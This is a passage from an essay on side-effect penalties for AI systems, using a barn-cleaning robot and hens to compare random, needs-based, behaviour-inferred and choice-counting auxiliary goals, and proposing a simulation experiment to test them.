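Krakovna told AXRP that a measure of side effects probably can't be both value-agnostic and useful, a point she credited to another researcher, Rohin Shah. She mentioned Stuart Armstrong's example of a robot that may knock a bucket of water into a swimming pool. People might not mind if the water is ordinary, but they would if it is some special kind, and the robot can't tell whether the spill matters without knowing something about what people want. Likewise, only knowledge about hens distinguishes the nest box from the pallets. If Krakovna is right, a designer who chooses random goals avoids stating any values, but the resulting robots are either careless about narrow losses or reluctant to work.

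The neutrality of random goals does have a measurable benefit, though. In 2022, Turner and colleagues tested agents on a goal that rewarded reaching the goal square without the side effect, and then on the opposite of that goal. On the first goal, the agent with random goals in its penalty beat the agent without a penalty by 472 points in the *Options* world and 495 in *Damage*. On the opposite goal, it fell behind by only 2 and 20 points. It could therefore still serve designers who turned out to want the reverse of what anyone expected. A needs-based penalty doesn't give this assurance. For hens, the loss is small, because nobody will want the AI to make them thirsty. For a less well understood animal, the loss could be serious, because the designer might have a need backwards.

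The same paper shows that choosing informative goals changes the agent's best behaviour as well as the size of the penalty. Until the designers in the paper's game reveal the true goal, the best behaviour balances the average reward across all possible goals against the ability to pursue whichever one they reveal. Under uniform random goals, every state has the same average reward, so only that ability matters. Under needs-based goals, a barn where the hens have water has a higher average reward than one where they don't. An agent that treated the list as its belief about the true goal would therefore start supplying water without being asked. A decrease-only penalty leaves out the average reward, so a designer who uses one has decided to use the list only to restrain the robot.

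Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers will find it hard to specify the distribution of possible goals, but they think existing methods are reasonably insensitive to it. The constructed example suggests that the choice of distribution matters little to the penalty for killing a hen but does affect the penalty for blocking her nest box. Lindner and colleagues also regard how to specify the value of side effects as an open question. Needs frameworks offer a partial answer for animals, and an experiment could show how good that answer is.

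### An experiment to test the difference

Calculations like the ones above are easy to get wrong. Filan told Krakovna on AXRP that he had once written down what her method would do in an example, then realised while preparing for the interview that he had misread the definition. Both thought running the code was more reliable. A suitable test would put a cleaning robot and a simulated hen in a small grid world and train several versions of the robot that differ only in their penalties.

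| Robot | Whose ability the penalty measures | Goals |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | No penalty | None |
| Random | The hen's | Random weights on all 20 resources |
| Needs-based | The hen's | The five listed needs |
| Shuffled list | The hen's | Five resources picked at random, with 0.20 on each |
| Mixed | The hen's | 70 per cent needs-based, 30 per cent random |
| Self-regarding | The robot's | The five listed needs |

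The shuffled list is the most important control. Needs-based goals differ from random ones both in their content and in how they concentrate weight on a few resources. If a shuffled list protected hens just as well, the content of the needs framework would not explain the protection. The self-regarding robot would show whether choosing the right goals is enough without also measuring the hen's ability to achieve them.

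The 2022 experiments by Turner and colleagues provide a way to score the robots. Each agent acted for ten steps and was then given a goal it had never seen. Its score was the reward it had already collected under that goal plus the most it could still obtain. In the barn, the score would be the reward the hen gets while the robot works plus the reward she goes on to get through her own imperfect behaviour. Her real preferences must stay hidden from whoever writes the list of needs. Otherwise the needs-based robot would win simply because it was scored on the same needs it was given. One team could build hens with seven needs each, varying slightly between hens, while another team wrote a list of five from the published frameworks.

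A fair comparison also requires testing a range of values for the multiplier λ, because a λ of 1 doesn't have the same effect with every set of goals. Alamdari and colleagues compared agents trained with different caring coefficients, and a similar comparison would show how much harm each robot does at a given level of cleaning. The researchers should also count how often each robot refuses harmless work, because otherwise a robot that never moved would get a perfect safety score.

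The barns should differ in how many other resources the hen loses when the robot blocks one. Random goals ought to catch up with needs-based ones as this number rises. If they catch up at two or three, the advantage in the constructed example matters little in practice. The final scores should come from layouts the robots have not trained on. Alamdari and colleagues suggest varying the simulated environment with methods from software testing, which would help find the barns where a penalty fails.

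Running a simulation can still give misleading results. Krakovna told AXRP about a flaw in her own sushi world. She had expected an agent that tries to keep its starting state reachable to push the sushi off the belt. It didn't, but only because no action could bring the starting state back, so every action got the same penalty. The barn simulation needs checks for flaws like this, including a version in which the needs-based robot should fail. The researchers could remove one need from the list at a time and confirm that the hens can no longer meet it.

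If the needs-based robot did better than both the random and the shuffled ones at the same level of cleaning, a small supervised trial with real hens would be a reasonable next step. The trial should again measure success by something other than the list. Observers could score the birds' general demeanour with Qualitative Behavioural Assessment, without knowing which penalty each barn's robot used.

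## What the needs lists leave out, and other sources of goals

In the constructed barn, a robot with needs-based goals cleared the corner where one hen liked to rest, because its list of needs did not include that corner. A better list might have included it, but some omissions are harder to fix. A designer could also get the goals from the animals' own behaviour, from a general measure of how much choice they have, or from raw welfare data.

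### One hen's preferences

A needs framework describes a typical animal. Littlewood, Heslop and Cobb (2023) point out in *The agency domain and behavioral interactions* that preferences can differ markedly between individuals, so a species' "normal" behaviour may be a poor guide to what a particular animal wants. Domestication has also changed some species so much that it is hard to say what their normal behaviour would be. Animals may even prefer fewer choices than people offer them, or something nobody has thought to offer.

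Rault, Bateson and colleagues (2025), in *A consensus on the definition of positive animal welfare*, allow for this variation. Their definition came out of a survey, a two-day discussion and a vote among twenty researchers at European institutions. It describes positive welfare as flourishing through mostly positive mental states and through growing competence and resilience. The positive states come from rewarding experiences, including "having choices and opportunities to actively pursue goals". What counts as rewarding depends on the individual as well as the species, so a situation that is good for one animal may do nothing for another, or even harm it. Rats from anxious strains, for example, play less with other rats. The definition is not yet operational, so a designer can't turn it directly into a reward function.

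The fourth of the Five Domains already covers goals that animals choose for themselves. Littlewood, Heslop and Cobb divide agency into choice, control and challenge to help assessors examine this domain. An animal has control when it can reliably get the result it wants. For example, automated grooming brushes can let dairy cows decide when to be brushed, whereas a brush on a timer might provide as many minutes of brushing without giving them any control.

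A designer could measure control as how much an animal's action changes the probability of an outcome. If a brush starts 95 per cent of the time when the animal pushes it and 5 per cent of the time when she doesn't, her control is 0.9. If a timer runs the brush half the time whatever she does, her control is zero. An auxiliary goal for grooming might not register a switch from the first brush to the second, but a goal for control would. Nobody seems to have tried this measure in a side-effect penalty.

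The best reply to the objection about agency is therefore that a needs list can include agency, as the frameworks increasingly do. In their 2026 update of the Five Provisions, Littlewood and colleagues rename "Appropriate Behaviour" as "Appropriate Choices". They report that John Webster has changed his fifth freedom to "freedom of choice". They also cite a review in which most experiments found better signs of welfare when animals could choose, although the experiments were few and covered a narrow range of species.

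Adding a general entry for choice to the needs list still wouldn't protect the hen's resting corner, because she would have many other places to go. The designer would have to track each hen and make her a separate list that includes the places she keeps returning to.

### A comfortable crate

Suppose the robot shuts a hen in a roomy crate with feed, water, dry litter, a nest box and a perch. Of the ten needs listed earlier, she loses at most one, the ability to get away from threats. With equal weights, locking her up counts as a loss of at most 10 per cent.

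This figure can rise if the designer takes more needs from the behavioural domain. There, Mellor and colleagues include the loneliness of social animals kept in separate enclosures, and the frustration of cats and dogs kept indoors with no substitute for hunting. If the designer adds company and exploration to the list, the hen in the crate loses three of twelve needs, or 25 per cent.

The penalty also depends on how much of each thing the designer counts as enough. Rault and colleagues cite a European recommendation of 3 square metres per calf to avoid problems with resting, but 20 square metres for the full expression of play. A robot that cut the space per calf from 20 square metres to 3 would cause no loss under a goal for rest but a large loss under a goal for play. Similarly, 20 grams of straw a day reduced tail-biting in pigs, but the time pigs spent rooting and handling straw kept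 rising up to about 250 grams. If the designer set the top of the scale at 20 grams, the robot could take away 92 per cent of the 250 grams without a penalty.

A hen who seems content in her crate is a harder case. Littlewood and colleagues (2023) hold that impeding agency harms welfare in itself. They consider a zoo that withholds stimulation because skilled, active animals are harder to contain. They reject this practice, partly because many such animals keep an inborn motivation to act. But they suggest that agency may matter less to animals in simple, stable surroundings. Browning defines welfare as an individual's subjective experience over its lifetime. On that view, the crate harms the hen only if it affects what she feels.

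Her behaviour may not settle the question, because animals in restricted conditions can pass from frustration to boredom and helplessness. A helpless hen may become inactive, which can look much like relaxation.

A penalty based on what the hen can do avoids part of this problem. If exploration is on the list, her attainable utility drops when the door shuts, even if she later stops trying to get out. The penalty is therefore stricter than an assessment of her feelings, and it may sometimes protect freedom that an animal doesn't care about. That mistake seems acceptable for a cleaning robot, which has no good reason to lock up hens.

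### Painless killing

Mellor and colleagues say their model can inform decisions about ending an animal's life by providing evidence on its quality of life, but if a hen dies instantly in her sleep, her death gives an assessor no unpleasant experience to grade. The World Organisation for Animal Health's definition of welfare, quoted in *The welfare of ill and injured feedlot cattle*, refers to the conditions in which an animal "lives and dies". This covers how an animal dies, but it doesn't obviously make an early death a loss.

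A score for present welfare can improve when animals die. If four hens score 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3, their average is 0.7. If the robot kills the hen that scores 0.3, the average rises to 0.83. Browning's lifetime view makes it easier to count her death as a harm, because she loses any good experiences she would have had.

A penalty on each hen's future attainable utility counts killing as a harm only if being alive earns her more reward than being dead. The reward suggested earlier for water was the negative of the hen's drive, so a hen who was 30 ml short had an attainable utility of −59.6. If a dead hen gets a reward of 0 for ever, killing the thirsty hen raises her attainable utility from −59.6 to 0, and a penalty that covers only decreases doesn't count it. A reward of −1 for every step near a machine has the same flaw, because a dead hen would get 0 instead.

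To fix this, the designer can add a constant for every step the hen is alive. Suppose she dies if her deficit exceeds 100 ml. The reward could be 1 − D/100 while she lives and 0 afterwards, where D is her deficit in millilitres. With a discount factor of 0.99, the thirsty hen has an attainable utility of 99.4, and killing her reduces it to 0.

Choosing the constant involves an ethical judgement. With this reward, every living hen scores above a dead one, however badly she is suffering, so putting her down always counts as a loss. A vet would disagree in some cases. But if the designer lowered the constant, some deaths would carry no penalty, and the robot might kill a hen whose condition it had misjudged. It is safer to keep the constant high and leave euthanasia to people.

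The baseline also affects the size of the loss. Suppose the farmer will send the flock to slaughter in ten days, and the discount factor is 0.99 per day. Under an inaction baseline, the penalty for killing a healthy hen today is then about a tenth of what it would be if no slaughter were planned. The slaughter itself adds no penalty, because it happens whether or not the robot acts.

### Wild and little-studied animals

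A hen barn may also contain mice, swallows and beetles. Farm codes give a designer little help with these animals, but Mellor and colleagues list uses of the Five Domains with wild, free-roaming and introduced animals, as well as whales and dolphins. Their nutrition domain includes problems that no keeper causes or solves, such as drought and the scarcity of food in winter.

Welfare assessments usually begin with a known animal and something people plan to do to it, but a robot's side effects can affect whatever happens to be nearby. An assessment of a mouse poison could cover every domain of the mouse's life and still omit the owl that eats the poisoned mouse. A designer therefore has to survey the surroundings before choosing a list of needs.

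For many species, we know too little to fill in much of the list. Mellor and colleagues say that essential information about some feelings is very limited or non-existent for less studied animals, including many wild ones. For example, it isn't clear whether sharks and other cartilaginous fish experience some kinds of pain, because nobody has found the necessary receptors in them.

Browning (2019) reviews the evidence and finds a general consensus that fish are sentient, meaning they can have pleasant and unpleasant experiences. Fish avoid harmful stimuli and respond less to new things when injured, and painkillers change this behaviour. Sceptics reply that fish lack the brain structures thought to create conscious experience in mammals. The evidence on invertebrates is less clear. One researcher she cites accepts that crabs, lobsters and cephalopods (octopuses and their relatives) are sentient,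 and considers bees, ants and spiders good candidates for investigation. Scientists have tested only a small fraction of species.

Ziesche mentions a proposal to study a few *indicator species* and generalise from them to others. A designer could then use research on other small birds to set rough goals for a swallow, but might include a need that swallows don't have. For a beetle, the designer doesn't even know whether there is any welfare to protect.

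The best reply is that the robot only has to leave open the gap a swallow flies through and keep away from her nest. It doesn't need a theory of the good life for a swallow, any more than it does for a hen. A short list of goals, such as staying alive, reaching food, moving about and raising young, would cover much of the damage a floor robot could do to most animals, but it would miss more particular needs like dustbathing. Random goals could cover some of what the list misses, but they would also make the robot refuse more harmless work.

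### The fox's food and the hen's life

Even a complete list of each animal's needs would not settle whose needs should take priority when they conflict, as when a fox needs to eat and a hen needs to stay alive.

If the designer includes both the hens and the fox, a decrease-only penalty favours whatever arrangement the robot found, rather than one animal over the other. Suppose a gap in the barn wall gives the fox a 40 per cent chance of a meal each night. Widening the gap would help the fox and harm the hens, and blocking it would do the reverse. The penalty counts only the losses, so it discourages the robot from doing either. The weights determine how strongly it discourages each change.

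For a robot with no authority over such matters, leaving things alone is often a reasonable default. If the robot has taken over shutting the hens in at dusk, the default can instead be what a competent keeper would do, as with the drinkers. Shutting the door then causes the fox no loss compared with the default, but the designer has decided the conflict between the fox and the hens by choosing that default.

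Even with more information about the animals, people would still have to decide how to weigh their conflicting interests. In *AI Ethics and Value Alignment for Nonhuman Animals*, Ziesche notes that welfare science mostly reveals the interests of individual animals, and that many of their preferences are selfish. Only humans may have a concept of what would be good for animals overall. Ziesche describes two ways of combining conflicting values. In a top-down approach, people settle on an ethical view for the system to follow, much as many have agreed on human rights. A bottom-up approach combines individual views, as in a vote. Thousands of hens would then outvote one fox, and the insects in a field might outvote all the other animals there.

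Estimates of animals' capacity for pleasure and suffering are too uncertain to use for weighting each animal. The research group Rethink Priorities, quoted by the animal advocacy organisation Anima International, estimates a pig's capacity at between 0.005 and 1.031 times a human's, with a median of 0.515. For shrimps, the range is 0 to 1.149, with a median of 0.031. Within these ranges, a shrimp could count for more than a pig or for nothing. They are 90 per cent ranges, so they don't cover every plausible value.

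### Learning what hens want by watching them

A designer could use an algorithm to infer the hens' goals instead of writing a list. *Inverse reinforcement learning* searches for a reward function that would explain recorded behaviour. Ziesche includes it among the methods that might give AI systems insight into animals' wellbeing, and gives elephants as an example. Nobody appears to have used rewards inferred from animals in a side-effect penalty.

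The method could find the resting corner, because the hen keeps going there. It could also detect differences between hens without anyone listing them. However, *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning Without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) describes two general weaknesses. The method relies on demonstrations by an agent that is good at getting what it wants, and these are often hard to collect in large numbers. Its results are also often ambiguous, since more than one reward function can explain the same behaviour.

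Suppose a hen chooses the corner over the middle of the floor 88 per cent of the time. In the usual model of imperfect choice, the logarithm of the odds equals β, her rationality parameter, multiplied by the difference in value between the two places. Here the natural logarithm of the odds, 0.88 to 0.12, is about 2. The corner is therefore worth about 2 more to her than the floor if β is 1, but only about 0.2 more if β is 10. We can't tell from her choices alone whether she is fairly careless with a strong preference or careful with a weak one. If the best drinker is also in the coolest part of the barn, we can't even tell from her visits whether she wants the water or the cool air.

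Franzmeyer and colleagues point out that when two agents share an environment, the best behaviour of the agent being helped depends on what the helper does, so nobody can record that behaviour before the helper exists. In the barn, recordings from before the robot arrived may not show what hens will want once it is there, such as a place to hide from it.

Hens can also show preferences only among the things they have. Hens raised without litter might rarely do anything from which an algorithm could infer that they want it. Worse, the algorithm might infer that caged hens like wire because they sham dustbathe, going through the motions of dustbathing on the wire floor. A needs list based on experiments with litter would avoid this mistake. It can also include disease prevention, which recordings of behaviour reveal no better than demand tests do.

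### Counting choices instead of naming goals

Franzmeyer and colleagues take another route. They train a helper to increase the choices of a second agent, the *leader*, without knowing or guessing what the leader wants. They define choice in three ways:

- *Discrete choice* is the number of situations the leader could be in after a given number of steps.
- *Entropic choice* measures the variety of those situations, taking into account how likely each one is.
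- *Immediate choice* looks only at the next step and measures how evenly the leader's probabilities are spread over its possible moves.

The second and third measures calculate variety as *entropy*, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possibility. A hen who is equally likely to make any of four moves has an immediate choice of 2 bits. The argument for all three measures resembles the one for random goals. Being able to reach many situations helps with most goals, probably including the leader's.

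#### Results in four simulated tasks

Two of the tests used small grids. In one, the leader could reach an apple only if the helper stood on a switch that held a door open. The helper learned to do this when it looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to later choices. In the other, the apple lay at the end of a dead-end corridor, and the helper only had to keep out of the way, which it did when its horizon was long enough. With a short horizon and a high discount factor, it stood in the entrance and kept the leader out, because the leader would have few choices in a dead end.

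An older method, based on the leader's capacity to affect its surroundings, did worse on these grids. Franzmeyer and colleagues tried it with horizons of 1, 3 and 12 steps. The agent using it opened the door only with a horizon of 3, and blocked the corridor with horizons of 3 and 12, so no horizon gave the right result in both tests.

The other two tests were more complex and used immediate choice. In a foraging game, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. The helper eventually performed about as well as one that received the leader's own reward. In a game of tag, three helpers protected the leader from pursuers. The pursuers caught the leader less often than when the helpers had trained on the leader's reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect this is because choice gave the helpers feedback at every step, while the leader's reward gave them feedback mainly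 when the leader was caught.

The measure was also higher when the leader did better. In the foraging game, with a cooperative partner, the leader's immediate choice averaged 55 per cent of the maximum and its reward was 94 per cent of the maximum. With a partner that moved at random, these figures fell to 19 per cent and 4 per cent. These results are impressive for a method with no information about goals. But in both of the larger games, the researchers calculated the leader's choice directly from its known behaviour, which a barn robot can't do for a hen.

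#### Why a nest box looks like a trap

The blocked corridor points to a serious risk for hens, because a nest box is a dead end. A robot that planned only a few steps ahead might keep a hen out of the box to preserve her choices. With a longer horizon, it would account for her being able to come out again.

Another problem with immediate choice is that a strong preference looks like a lack of choice. Suppose a hen about to lay has a 97 per cent chance of stepping towards the nest and a 1 per cent chance of each of three other moves. Her immediate choice is only about 0.24 bits. If the robot hid the nest and she then chose equally among the four moves, it would rise to 2 bits, so the robot would count hiding the nest as an improvement at the time she most needed it.

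Littlewood and colleagues give a reason to expect such failures in their 2026 update. In their view, the value of choice depends on more than the number of options. The options have to give the animal real control over outcomes that matter to it, and should be neither trivially easy nor impossibly complex. A robot that counts situations has no information about which outcomes matter to the animal.

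Counting choices works better where the needs list is weakest. The crated hen can reach far fewer situations than before, so the count falls when she is confined, even if nobody listed exploration as a need. The method can also apply to an animal whose needs nobody has studied, provided the robot can predict where the animal might go. The table compares how a penalty would register five losses under each source of goals.

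| Loss to the hen | Needs list | Rewards inferred from her behaviour | Count of reachable situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her favourite resting corner | Missed | Counted | Barely counted |
| A nest box just before she lays | Counted | Counted, if she has used one before | Barely counted, or mistaken for a gain |
| The arrival of her first litter, which the robot prevents | Counted | Probably missed | Barely counted |
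| Protection from infected droppings | Counted | Missed | Missed, unless the robot predicts illness |
| Freedom to leave a well-stocked crate | Depends on the behavioural entries | Counted, if she tries to get out | Counted |

Combining sources looks better than relying on any one. The needs list could provide the main goals, with small weights on the places each hen visits often and on the number of places she can reach over a long horizon. The designer would have to choose how much weight each source gets, and there is even less evidence for those weights than for the needs.

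### Raw data instead of human conclusions

Ziesche's main recommendation would bypass needs frameworks. AI systems would receive all the available data on animals, which could come from microchips, camera traps and satellites, and analyse it themselves. Ziesche considers it critical that the systems get the raw data and not the conclusions people have drawn from it.

The argument is that people tend to draw self-serving conclusions because their interests conflict with those of animals, and that they also know too little. An AI system might find patterns in the data that no researcher has noticed. Both points apply to needs frameworks, because the committees behind the Five Freedoms were advising on how to farm animals, and nobody has checked every species for needs that people would find hard to imagine.

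Raw data can be biased too, because people decide which animals to monitor and what to measure. Ziesche acknowledges that wearable sensors and physiological studies are more common for domestic and farm animals than for wild ones. Even detailed records from thousands of caged hens might show almost nothing about how hens would behave outside cages.

The data also doesn't show which patterns are good for the animal. A hen's heart rate may go up because she is frightened or because she is running to food. Before a system can learn to recognise wellbeing, people have to decide what counts as evidence of it. Ziesche makes such a decision, as an exception, for endangered species. Ziesche assumes that self-preservation is in every species' interest and would instruct AI systems to act on it directly.

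A penalty built this way would also be harder to understand than a needs list. If a robot learned from millions of recordings that clearing a certain corner was harmful, a vet might be unable to tell whether this reflected a real need or a camera fault. This matters most for errors that favour the farmer, which an opaque system might also have learned.

A more modest use of raw data would be to test and extend the list. If tracking showed that hens became restless after the robot removed an unlisted object, researchers could investigate and perhaps add an entry. People would still decide what to add, with the biases Ziesche worries about, but others could see what they had decided.

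### How specific should an AI's values be?

A list with entries for dustbathing and perches gives an AI system very specific values. People who want AI systems to take animals into account debate whether that is wise. Anima International arranges the possible values on a scale from broad to specific. It starts with compassion and fairness, followed by reducing suffering and increasing happiness in all sentient minds. Next, designers might set exact trade-offs, such as treating one minute of excruciating pain as equal to 100 hours of annoying pain. The most specific values are outcomes such as replacing all animal farming with cultivated meat.

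The organisation's post is mainly about future systems that would be more intelligent than people. If any sufficiently intelligent agent would arrive at the same moral truth, tying such systems to today's conclusions could do enormous harm. If not, there is no reason to expect their conclusions to be better than ours. The post expresses doubt that intelligence is enough to reach moral truth, since many highly intelligent people who believe in fairness give animals almost no moral weight. It therefore proposes fixing a few broad values and leaving quantitative and practical questions to the later systems, but expresses uncertainty about where to draw the line.

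The author's confidence falls as the values become more specific. The author is 98 per cent confident in treating animals as sentient and 85 per cent confident in reducing suffering and increasing happiness, partly because autonomy might matter more than wellbeing. Confidence drops to 70 per cent for abolishing the slaughter of animals for food, clothing and research. A practical argument for broad values is that more people at AI companies and elsewhere are likely to support them. The author calls the smallest sufficient set "minimum viable values".

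But a specific claim can also be very certain. The claim that hens need water is more specific than any of these principles and much harder to dispute. The post uses this when it proposes training AI systems on many practical cases that people agree about, so that the systems infer a general policy from them. For instance, a purchasing agent should choose higher-welfare eggs if the extra cost is reasonable. The author doesn't know whether that policy would carry over to questions far from the training cases, such as whether to end predation.

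There is also some evidence that broad values are not enough in practice. The author led a team that evaluated current AI models, and most of the models called animal welfare important when asked directly. They differed more in how often they noticed effects on animals that a request didn't clearly point to, and most in whether they stood up for animals when this conflicted with something else or the user objected. A cleaning robot with a general concern for hens could likewise fail to notice that raking out a nest box matters to them.

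Another worry in the post applies less to a side-effect penalty. The author would like to give AI systems degrees of confidence in moral claims, but thinks current training of language models conveys something closer to a yes or a no. In a penalty, a designer can include confidence directly as a number. If the designer is 70 per cent sure that ducks need a nest, and would give nesting a weight of 0.20 if they do and zero if they don't, the average weight is 0.14. The designer can change this weight when new evidence appears.

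How specific the values should be depends on what the system can do. A detailed list suits a floor robot, because it is unlikely to work out from the idea of compassion that hens need to dustbathe, and the harm it can do is limited to one barn. A system that managed every farm in a country would need broader values as well, and people would need to be able to revise its list. The Five Domains model, for example, was revised seven times between 1994 and 2020.
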